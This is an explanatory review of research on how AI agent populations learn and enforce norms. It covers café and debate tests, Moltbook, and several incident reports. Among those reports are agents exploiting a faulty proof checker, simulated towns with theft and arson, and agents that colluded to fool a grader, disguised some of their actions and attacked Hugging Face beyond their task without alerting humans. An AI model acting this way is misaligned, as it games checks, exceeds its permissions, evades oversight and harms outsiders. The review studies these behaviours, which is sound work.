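Banning false reporters worked very well against agents with orders to misuse the system, because those agents soon got themselves banned. But it did worse than chance among the badly trained chatbots, since it also banned well-behaved agents for honest mistakes. Reputation with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tried, so it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best scheme could catch the same share of rule-breakers as the original one with half the rate of wrongful bans.

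These scores measure who was banned, not whether the threat of a ban improved any agent's behavior. A population can become more law-abiding just because the offenders were removed. The newcomer in GovSim that cut its catch is better evidence that an agent can respond to disapproval, but it is only one example. Tests in which agents must discover a hidden norm measure that ability directly.

### Moral judgements that depend on the order of reasons

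Unlike Ye and Steinhardt's agents, which were given the rules, an agent without rules has to weigh the reasons itself. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, June 2026) tested how steadily models do this. It used 200 dilemmas with no obvious answer, each with one reason for an action and one against, in 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

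Swapping the order of the two reasons changed 13–22% of the models' judgements. On average, the later reason had more influence, but this effect was statistically significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Presenting the reasons in separate messages instead of together changed 10–24% of judgements. When the simulated user stated an opinion, the Gemini and GPT models moved towards it by 2–6.5% on average, while Claude did not shift significantly. Irrelevant remarks about the weather had no effect.

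Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because models can answer the same question differently on different runs and the experimenters did not repeat each conversation with several random seeds. But chance would not consistently favour the later reason. The dilemmas were also close calls, so the results do not suggest that reordering the arguments would change these models' answers in clear cases such as murder.

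The way a researcher asks for a judgement can also change it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared three structured formats, including one that asked for the verdict first and one that asked for the explanation first. Across the formats, 35.2% of verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 changed. Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that an apparent preference for one answer can come from the form of the question, and that researchers should vary the form before concluding what a model values.

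Training can also make a model's moral judgments more consistent without making them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained by rewarding its own moral arguments. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's 6.6% of the time. But when given each side of a dispute separately, the model agreed with whoever was telling the story almost as often after training (44.0%) as before (45.3%).

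### Telling incentives, training and prompts apart

A group of AI agents may avoid overfishing a lake because restraint benefits them, because they were trained on text in which people praised it, or because the wording of the prompt led them to it. An experimenter can find out which only by changing one of these factors and holding the others constant.

Changing the payoffs tests whether an agent responds to incentives. If the public goods game multiplied contributions by 8 instead of 1.6, each token would return about 1.14 to its contributor in a group of seven. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would then contribute all 20 tokens instead of none. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's main numbers for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, and also retold the game as a story. Llama mostly kept cooperating and o1-mini mostly kept defecting. This makes it less likely that Llama was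 responding closely to the payoffs, or that o1-mini defected only because it recognised a textbook problem.

Researchers can test whether a prompt's wording affects the results by changing words that should not matter. When De Marzo and colleagues called the two opinions "yes" and "no", the models strongly favored "yes", whichever opinion the majority held. The researchers therefore labeled the opinions with meaningless letters and kept swapping them. Otherwise, a shared bias toward one word could have looked like a group reaching agreement.

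Ye and Steinhardt provide the clearest evidence about the effects of training. Their good and bad agents started as the same model and played the same games for the same rewards, so the extra training explains why the bad ones broke more rules. That training does not explain why the original model cooperated as much as it did. To find out whether moral writing was responsible, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with and without it, which would be very expensive for large models.

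Even then, they would not know what kind of rule an agent was following. The agents that De Marzo and colleagues tested responded to what others did, but a social norm in Bicchieri's sense also depends on what others think one ought to do. An experimenter could test for this by telling agents in some runs that the others disapprove of large catches, and in other runs that they don't mind, while keeping the others' catches the same. An agent that held back in every run might still be acting from habit rather than principle. At its low and medium settings, for example, o3-mini contributed about half its tokens every round, whatever the others did.

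## Tests of whether AI newcomers can learn a community's norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains normative competence, the ability to learn from sanctions how to behave, with the example of a new employee at a care home. She has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when she may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. These rules are unwritten, so she watches what others do and notices who gets frowned at. A care robot in the same building would also need this competence.

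Ordinary norms are a poor test of this ability. Language models' training data contains many descriptions of queues, so a model that waits its turn may only be reproducing them. Li and colleagues therefore invented silly rules, and *Reading the Room* takes the same approach. A rule that exists only inside the test can't be in the training data, so a model that follows it reliably has probably learned it from the group.

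### A café with a hidden norm

In NormGym, the newcomer enters a simulated café, a grid on which six to ten agents move one square at a time or wait. It has its own errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door. It earns 10 points for each of these two goals and loses 0.1 points for each step.

A hidden norm applies to everyone in the café. An agent that breaks it loses 20 points, as much as the whole errand is worth, and a red cross visible to the others marks the agent for one step. The other agents follow scripts. One ignores the norm and the rest obey it, so the newcomer has violations to learn from.

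At every step the newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm. After 200 steps the guess is fixed, and the newcomer runs three more errands in the café and three in a new place, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route on these errands always breaks the norm. The newcomer passes a test only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm, which Li and colleagues call joint success.

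Both conditions are necessary because an agent that never moves breaks no rules. Li and colleagues also trained simple agents from scratch, without a language model, for a million steps on each norm. When the agents lost no points for violations and collisions, they reached nearly all their goals in the café. When they lost points for both, they reached at most 16% of their goals, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing but wait.

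One of the norms requires an unusually shaped queue, which goes one square to the left from the counter and then straight back into the room. A newcomer can walk directly to the counter, but it receives a red cross if it does. It might conclude that it has to queue, but lining up directly in front of the counter, as people do in most cafés, would also break the norm. It has to notice where the others stand, join the end of their line and move up when the next square is free.

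Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, worked out the main parts of a queue norm of this kind, but its final guess included two rules that did not exist, one about which way to leave and one about keeping clear of the queue, the doorways and a display area. This was typical of its final guesses, in which 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the true norm and another 29% repeated information from its instructions. An imaginary rule does little harm in the game if the newcomer can still finish its errand. In a care home, a robot that invented no-go areas could get in people's way, and other newcomers who watched it might learn its mistakes.

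### How well the models did

The 50 norms belong to four families:

- **Access:** where an agent may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- **Procedure:** how or when an agent may move. For example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination:** what shape the queue takes.
- **Allocation:** who gets what. For example, agents in orange shirts sit at the top left.

The table shows the percentage of tests that each newcomer passed. The figures for the four families come from the familiar café.

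| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, a small open model | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
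| Best person on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The main difficulty was working out the norm, rather than running the errands or obeying the norm once it was known. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked the norm out. Opus 5 did almost as well in new places as in the café, which suggests that it had learned something more general than which squares to avoid.

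The human results show that people can pass the tests, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that a typical person would beat Opus 5. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best attempt for each.

The hardest family of norms varied by model. Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on norms about queues, but worse on norms about who gets what. Each model's score for a family is based on only 33 to 48 tests, so small differences mean little.

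### Learning from other agents' mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses. Guesses improved most after a newcomer's own violation, less after it saw another agent receive a cross, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own.

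In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept its theory until it received a penalty itself.

A good reasoner would also learn more from a penalty than from one permitted step, because a permitted step rules out very little. But 173 permitted steps should have been enough to refute this theory. The design of the test may explain part of the difference. The newcomer has a written record of its last ten steps, including its own violations, and of up to five of its older violations. Other agents' violations appear only as crosses in the picture of the current step. An experimenter could test how much this matters by recording everyone's violations in the same way.

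Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. For each family, they trained it on some of the norms and tested it on the rest, 17 in all. The training used one of four tasks: picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, or a mixture of the last two.

The model improved at each task it practised. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. But this barely helped it as a newcomer. Its joint success rose from zero to 13.7% (seven of 51 tests) with the mixed training, and to no more than 4% with any other kind. It still hardly revised its guesses after seeing what others did. The training may have transferred poorly because each example required one answer about one moment, so the model never practised revising its guesses over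 a whole visit. A larger model might also have gained more from the training.

### A debate that shuts newcomers out

*Reading the Room* has three language models debate difficult exam questions over several rounds. Two of them know a hidden norm about how to write messages. The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, gives more correct answers when it can read the others' reasoning, but it loses access to that reasoning if its message breaks the norm, because they then reply only "No response."

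The norm might be to include a star emoji, begin with the made-up word "gramblix" or write "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more over 50 questions. It can tell from a refusal that something was wrong with its message, but not what. People often show disapproval in a similar way, by falling silent.

The simplest version of the newcomer had a record of its last ten debates and no other help. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, and its answers were correct less than 30% of the time. The experimenters then added a component that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four:

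- **Direct editing** rewrites a draft to resemble the group's messages, without stating any rule. It was the most successful, with an average of 61% of messages following the norm.
- **Infer and edit** first states a rule, using examples of the group's messages, and then edits the draft to fit. Its success ranged from 6% when it ran on Qwen3 8B to 63% on the larger Gemma 4 31B, probably because a wrong guess spoils the edits that follow.
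- **Contrastive inference** compares the group's messages with those that the group refused to answer. It learned some norms extremely well and others not at all.
- **Theory of mind** keeps track of its own guess and of what each of the other agents seems to believe. It did especially well with norms about symbols. In a smaller trial on Qwen3 8B with six norms, it followed them 20% of the time, compared with 2% for infer and edit.

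The experimenters conclude that a newcomer needs some structure for inferring norms as well as a memory. But the instructions may explain part of the improvement. The newcomer with only a memory was not told to look for a norm, only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage. Every added component came with an instruction either to find the group's norm or to match its way of writing. Giving the memory-only newcomer a one-line hint that the group had an unstated rule would show how much the extra structure contributes.

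Its failure is still worrying, because real communities rarely announce that they have unwritten rules. The newcomers in NormGym had an advantage because they were prompted to infer a social norm. A model that can find a norm when asked to may still not suspect that one exists when nobody mentions it.

Some newcomers probably scored low because they had trouble following a rule, rather than discovering it. Newcomers followed norms about inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase 61% of the time, but norms about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. Even a model that knows such a rule can miscount. It is harder to explain why, with direct editing on Qwen3 8B, newcomers began their messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the norm required that. The two rules are equally simple, so the component had not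 acquired a general ability to learn how messages should begin.

### Copying too much

People in a community also have habits that nobody enforces, so the experimenters gave individual agents in the debate harmless quirks. In one case the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, and the quirks were using a star symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The theory-of-mind component inferred that every message must contain all four.

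In general, components that followed the true norm more often also copied quirks more often, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The two that took refusals into account copied quirks somewhat less.

Copying everything is sensible when it has no downside, because a message with an unnecessary star still gets an answer. To give copying a downside, the experimenters limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that recognized the norm would have kept the emoji and dropped the sonnet, but newcomers followed the norm much less often and also got fewer questions right. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model for running the components, both measures fell by more than half. This is fairly strong evidence that the components could not distinguish the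 norm from the quirks, although a sonnet may also make a single emoji harder to notice.

Li and colleagues found less of this confusion in a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They took eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a needless habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still passed every test on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it took the pauses to mean that agents were queueing and giving way to one another, and missed the real norm, which forbade leaving by the bottom door. Because the model had already mastered all eight norms, the result does not show how such habits would affect it while it was struggling to learn one.

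Children copy needless actions too, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a typical experiment, in which an adult obtains a reward with one useful action and one needless one. Most children then perform both. When a puppet skips the needless action, children often criticise it unprompted. They seem to think everyone should perform the whole sequence. An earlier experiment by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also supported this explanation over the alternatives that children misunderstand what produces the reward or copy to bond with the adult.

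*Reading the Room* contrasts the models with children, who copy needless actions less when copying leaves them worse off. But people are not always so selective. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested 89 preschoolers and found that they copied someone who had behaved badly towards another person as readily as someone who had helped. The children preferred the helper's method only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment copied almost indiscriminately. Copying first and learning the reasons later may be useful, because it lets people pick up customs whose purpose they can't see.

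A more important difference is that the children criticized the puppet, which suggests that they apply the rule to others as well as to themselves. Neither AI test lets the newcomer sanction anyone, although Li and colleagues include sanctioning in their account of normative competence. Both tests therefore measure whether a newcomer complies with a norm, but not whether it would help maintain it.

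### Simplified communities

The agents in the café cannot speak, so the newcomer can't do what most people would and ask where the queue ends. The agents don't enforce the norm either, because the software produces the red crosses. In the debate, the two agents that enforce the norm are small language models, which refuse to answer and don't explain why. In experiments with people, communication affected the value of punishment more than any other feature that Alsobay and colleagues varied.

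In other ways the tests are easier than real life. Each community has one unchanging norm, which its established members agree on. In NormGym, sanctions are also immediate, public and always correct. Real disapproval may come days later or behind someone's back, and it may fall on the wrong person, as it did in the cities where students punished generous players. A newcomer that struggles to learn from red crosses would probably find it even harder to learn from real disapproval.

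Silly rules, however, have no obvious purpose to help a newcomer guess them. A robot in a care home could guess that residents want quiet at night because they are asleep, but it couldn't work out in the same way that a queue should bend to the left. Opus 5 might therefore do much better than 55.3% on norms with an obvious purpose. These tests can't show how much better, because they exclude such norms to rule out prior knowledge.

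Both tests also introduce one newcomer at a time, while a company might send in dozens of copies of the same model at once. If the copies shared a wrong guess, each would see many others acting on it and could take that as confirmation. With enough copies, the established members might adopt the mistake too, since populations of AI agents have conformed to a committed minority when it was large enough.

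### Writing norms down or learning them by taking part

GPT-5.6 Sol passed more than twice as many tests when it was given the norm in advance, so developers should state norms whenever they can. They can't state all of them, so models will have to learn some on the spot, and the tests suggest which ones a model could safely learn that way. If models learn mainly from their own violations, people have to put up with each violation. Residents can forgive a robot for standing in the wrong place in a queue, but they can't be expected to let it learn about medical privacy by revealing their diagnoses, so developers should specify that rule beforehand.

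The scripted agents in the café cannot give the newcomer any recognition, yet Opus 5 passed more than half the tests there. A newcomer can therefore learn what a norm requires without recognition, as long as it can see how others behave and what draws a sanction.

Even a perfect score would not show that the newcomer regarded the norm as binding. The newcomer's prompt includes a 20-point penalty for a violation, so an agent that cared only about points would also wait in the crooked queue. An experimenter could test for this by removing the newcomer's penalty while the other agents still made clear that they expected it to queue. If it kept queueing, points could not be the reason, though it might just be acting from habit. The experimenter could then have everyone else in the café abandon the norm, which would help show whether the newcomer was following a habit or a social norm.

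An experimenter could also adapt the puppet test from the studies of children, using another agent as the puppet. If the newcomer saw that agent jump the queue and gave up points to object, it would be acting as though the norm applied to everyone. But language models are trained on many complaints about queue-jumping, so the newcomer might only be repeating them.

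## Reports on AI populations left to run

In the café and debate experiments, researchers chose one norm in advance and watched whether a newcomer found it. Other researchers have let many agents run together for days or months and then examined what they did. Such populations can produce behaviour nobody thought to test for, but its causes are hard to identify because so many things differ at once.

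### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there in topic forums called *submolts*, and people are only supposed to watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 184,909 active agents had written about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 6 October.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms in the site's first month. They used software to group posts by meaning within each of the 189 submolts (forums) that had at least 100 posts. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they showed a clear norm. It found at least one group that did in 130 of the forums (68.8%).

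A "norm" here is only a recurring kind of post. The ten most typical posts in a group will inevitably be similar, and agents that run on similar models may write alike without influencing each other. Feng and colleagues checked the judge against posts from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, which all contain a line of code in a fixed format. Its verdicts matched the code almost perfectly, which shows that it can detect a rigid format but not that it can distinguish a norm from a shared topic.

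The trading posts also provoked complaints, which are better evidence of norms. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 trading posts, 96% of the day's total. In forums unrelated to trading, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the trading posts, and 305 of these were complaints. Most of the complaints were blunt, such as one about "mint spam" that had driven out actual conversation. Sixty of these forums discussed the trading posts but had received none, and half of the sixty produced at least one complaint.

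These complaints are sanctions in Leibo and colleagues' sense, even if the offenders never read them. But complaining took the agents almost no effort, and an agent whose feed is full of spam has its own reasons to object. The complaints were also few compared with the roughly 600,000 trading posts on the site that month, and the data contain no evidence that any agent stopped trading because of them.

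Moltbook's agents also had little contact with one another. Nearly two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of pairs commented on each other's posts. Votes may have influenced the agents more. After their most popular post, 71% of the agents Feng and colleagues examined wrote posts that matched their stated interests less closely than before. But agents drifted away from those interests over time anyway, so popularity may not have caused the change.

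### How much people steered the agents

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents at the end of its first week, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports both figures and adds that a security flaw let people post directly as any agent. People may therefore have been behind some of the most widely shared stories about the site, such as those of agents founding a religion or declaring hostility to humanity.

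Li used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from activity prompted by their owners. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, and one that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.3. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

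Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

When the site reopened after a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, though those owners didn't necessarily dictate posts. Li found no connection between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in what it wrote, such as promotional language.

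Regular timing doesn't show that an agent's opinions are its own either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules. An agent that woke every four hours to complain about spam might have been doing what its owner had asked. But few owners can have foreseen the flood of trading posts when they wrote those files, so many of the complaints probably came from agents that applied broader instructions, or habits learned in training, to a new nuisance.

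### A hundred agents and a faulty proof checker

Google DeepMind researchers put 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and with no separate owners to steer them, into a simulated scientific conference with 71 mathematical problems to prove. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the agents could post on a public board, send private messages, read accepted proofs in a shared library and report faults. Their instructions forbade cheating. An accepted proof closed its problem to everyone else, so the agents were also competing to prove each problem first.

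The agents had solved 37 problems properly when one discovered that the automatic checker would accept proofs that didn't establish the required result. Others learned the trick from the library and from messages. It spread in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to close the remaining 34 problems.

Kumari reports that about 9% of the agents took up cheating, and another 5% joined them after first following the rules. About 24% became whistleblowers, outnumbering the cheats by 24 to 14. The other 62% never learned of the trick.

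One whistleblower came across the trick after losing a difficult problem. It warned other agents, filed formal reports and stopped working until someone fixed the checker. Another confirmed the fault for itself, posted about it on the public board, filed a report and left. Others argued that the agents that cheated should lose their credit and the problems should be reopened. None of them could remove a false proof or penalise anyone, and nobody was reading the reports as they came in.

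The researchers hadn't asked the agents to police one another, which makes this stronger evidence of norm enforcement than the complaints on Moltbook. But the agents knew that proofs had to be genuine, and they were playing scientists, who are expected to object to fraud. Many also had a selfish reason to complain, since the cheats were taking problems they might have solved themselves. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the whistleblower that stopped working, although by then it had little chance of winning a problem honestly.

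Some agents changed sides when they saw false proofs accepted, and began to treat whatever the checker allowed as the real rule. They behaved like people who follow a social norm in Bicchieri's sense and stop expecting others to comply. The whistleblowers kept to the original rule although others were breaking it and benefiting, as someone who held it as a moral norm would. But all the agents ran on the same model, so the difference may come from what each happened to read and in what order.

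This case doesn't show whether the warnings held back any cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments that varied the warnings. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one honest warning in the team's chat, and 2 after two warnings. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated when they could see the cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no such label. DeepMind's whistleblowers faced the harder situation, because the library was full of accepted cheats.

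### Towns with laws and arsonists

In May 2026, Emergence AI, a company that helps businesses build AI applications, published *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which describes five simulated towns of ten agents each. The towns ran for about two weeks. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, kept diaries, and could pass proposals with 70% of the vote. They had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software let agents punch, intimidate and set fires.

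The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in the models that ran the agents.

| Model | Recorded crimes | What became of the town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All the agents died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | It ended after about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising when the run stopped |
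| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |

A low crime count is a poor measure of how well a town cooperates. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they died because they didn't do what they needed to survive. The Claude agents kept everyone alive and voted for 98% of proposals, but Emergence AI itself suspects they were rubber-stamping them.

In the mixed town, Claude agents stole and intimidated others, although they had committed no crimes among themselves. Emergence AI suggests that they learned unsafe norms from their neighbours to compete or survive. That may be right, but agents might also steal if they were short of energy or had just been robbed, even if they had never seen another agent steal. Researchers could test this by surrounding Claude agents with neighbours that take a great deal of energy lawfully. If the Claude agents still stole, scarcity would be a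 better explanation than learning from neighbours.

In September the company released results from seven more towns, which ran for up to 16 days. This time its researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false news. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted other agents' false information without checking it and voted to "kill" a peer. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, says that the all-Grok town ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate, while the other towns lasted more than two weeks.

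Each town's language also changed. Agents running on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those running on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Populations in controlled experiments have also settled on conventions that nobody planned. The company's chief executive saw the towns' language changes as clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent, but people who work together also develop shorthand that outsiders can't follow, usually without meaning to hide anything.

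These results need some caution. Emergence AI ran each of the May towns several times and says the broad pattern held, but the figures come from a single run that it considered representative. The company also sells agent software and concludes in its report that autonomous agents need formally verified safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in dramatic failures. In May it said it was not making causal claims about the models.

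### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate tests of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they began working together to fool the program grading them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to try to learn how the grading worked.

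Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of these agents' actions and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that some agents risked or gave up their task to gain information for the others. Some did experiments that ended their own run. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably ones with little working time left.

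One agent had a lot of time left and worried about wasting its chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to run a risky test, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The agent noted that its "gut" was against running the test but that fairness favoured it, and decided to keep its word. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it then ran the test.

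Many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, because they expected the grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them for having seen the answer improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, and they could have passed. They gave up more than they realised, but because they thought they had little to lose, their sacrifices are weaker evidence of generosity than they first appear. The agent that had invented one kind of experiment backed out at the end of its own run because it judged the risk to its task too high.

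A small fraction of the agents worked only on their own task, but Wijk and colleagues noticed none of these urging others to do the work that would benefit everyone. Most agents freely shared what they found, even when this didn't help with their own task. The agents also developed rules for their common projects. An agent could call a "hold" on shared work or "veto" a plan. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. This behaviour was conventional in Leibo and colleagues' sense because the agent looked for a precedent.

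Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead.

The agents' norms mostly protected other agents, and their cooperation made the harm to outsiders worse. One agent did veto another's proposal to email a real researcher and ask for private data, calling it manipulation, and the other obeyed. But more than 90% of the agents that had been using the message board for some hours joined the attack on Hugging Face, though many recognised that it was outside their task or unethical. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

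Wijk and colleagues could not read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise them. The summarising agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. The quotations show what some agents wrote, but the researchers can't tell how common such reasoning was or whether it caused the agents' actions.

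### Membership, imitation or instruction

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations for the sacrifices from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Companies train models to be agreeable, so they may give in to pressure. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice. And some training rewards a group of agents for reaching a shared goal. An OpenAI researcher told METR's team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so the last possibility is a serious one.

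Self-interest is another possible explanation, since many of the agents thought they had little to lose. A reader of *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* objects that an agent expecting "permadeath" has no later rounds in which others could reciprocate. The trader whose partner is about to emigrate faces the same problem. The reader adds that if the agents identify with the whole swarm, it is unclear what counts as self-interest.

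Instructions explain part of the behaviour in every case. Owners configure the agents on Moltbook, DeepMind told its agents not to cheat, and OpenAI's agents often treated assignments from other agents as orders. One reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes distinguishing obedience from concern for the group by testing whether an agent's willingness to make a sacrifice rises with the pressure on it or with its own estimate of how much the group will benefit. METR's cases include both obedience and concern, since some agents took risks for the others before anyone had begun recruiting.

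Imitation of human norms is harder to rule out. People have written many complaints about spam, exposures of scientific fraud and stories of heroic self-sacrifice, so the training data contains examples of every norm in these reports. Even "hold" and "veto" resemble the way software teams manage shared work. The controlled tests avoid this difficulty by using invented rules, but newcomers in those tests only had to follow the rules, and none of the reports describes agents enforcing a rule that no human group has had.

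The evidence is weakest for the claim that agents enforce norms *because* they belong to a group. On Moltbook, complaints came from forums that the trading posts had never reached. OpenAI's agents often offered help as soon as they found the message board, before anyone there had treated them as members. Ye and Steinhardt's results also suggest that training and incentives matter a lot.

Recognition does seem to have mattered in one respect. The agent that tried to postpone its test was among other agents that treated its word as binding on the agent itself, unlike a robot whose customers hold only its owner to its word. The agent gave this as one of its reasons for going ahead. Two machines can apparently hold each other to a commitment even if no person recognises either of them. A single case can't show whether the agent would have kept its word without the reminder.

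### What a better record would contain

One well-documented case can refute a general claim. DeepMind's whistleblowing agents show that agents can object to cheating without being told to police one another, and Emergence AI's town of mixed models shows that a model that behaves well among its own copies may not do so among other models. Neither case can show how often such behavior occurs or isolate its cause.

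To do better, observers would need to record several things that these reports mostly lack:

- **Instructions.** Each agent's prompt, its owner's later messages and any orders from other agents, with times, would show which objections somebody had asked for.
- **Silence.** Feng and colleagues counted agents that complained, but a rate of enforcement also requires a count of those that saw a violation and did nothing.
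- **Costs and effects.** An objection means more if the agent gave something up to make it, and it works as a sanction only if somebody then behaves differently.
- **A comparison.** *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) names the lack of a similar human forum as the main gap in its own study of Moltbook. Simulated towns can go further and repeat the same fortnight many times with one thing changed.

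The agents must also be unable to alter the record. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found actions that agents had disguised, all of them small and easy to spot.

Researchers could also use such records to test whether agents object to cheating because they belong to the group. Before the run starts, researchers could tell half the agents that they will stay with the group, and the other half that they are visitors who will leave after a day and never return. Both halves would have the same model, the same rules and the same chances to see someone cheat. If the visitors objected as often as the members, belonging to the group could hardly be the reason.
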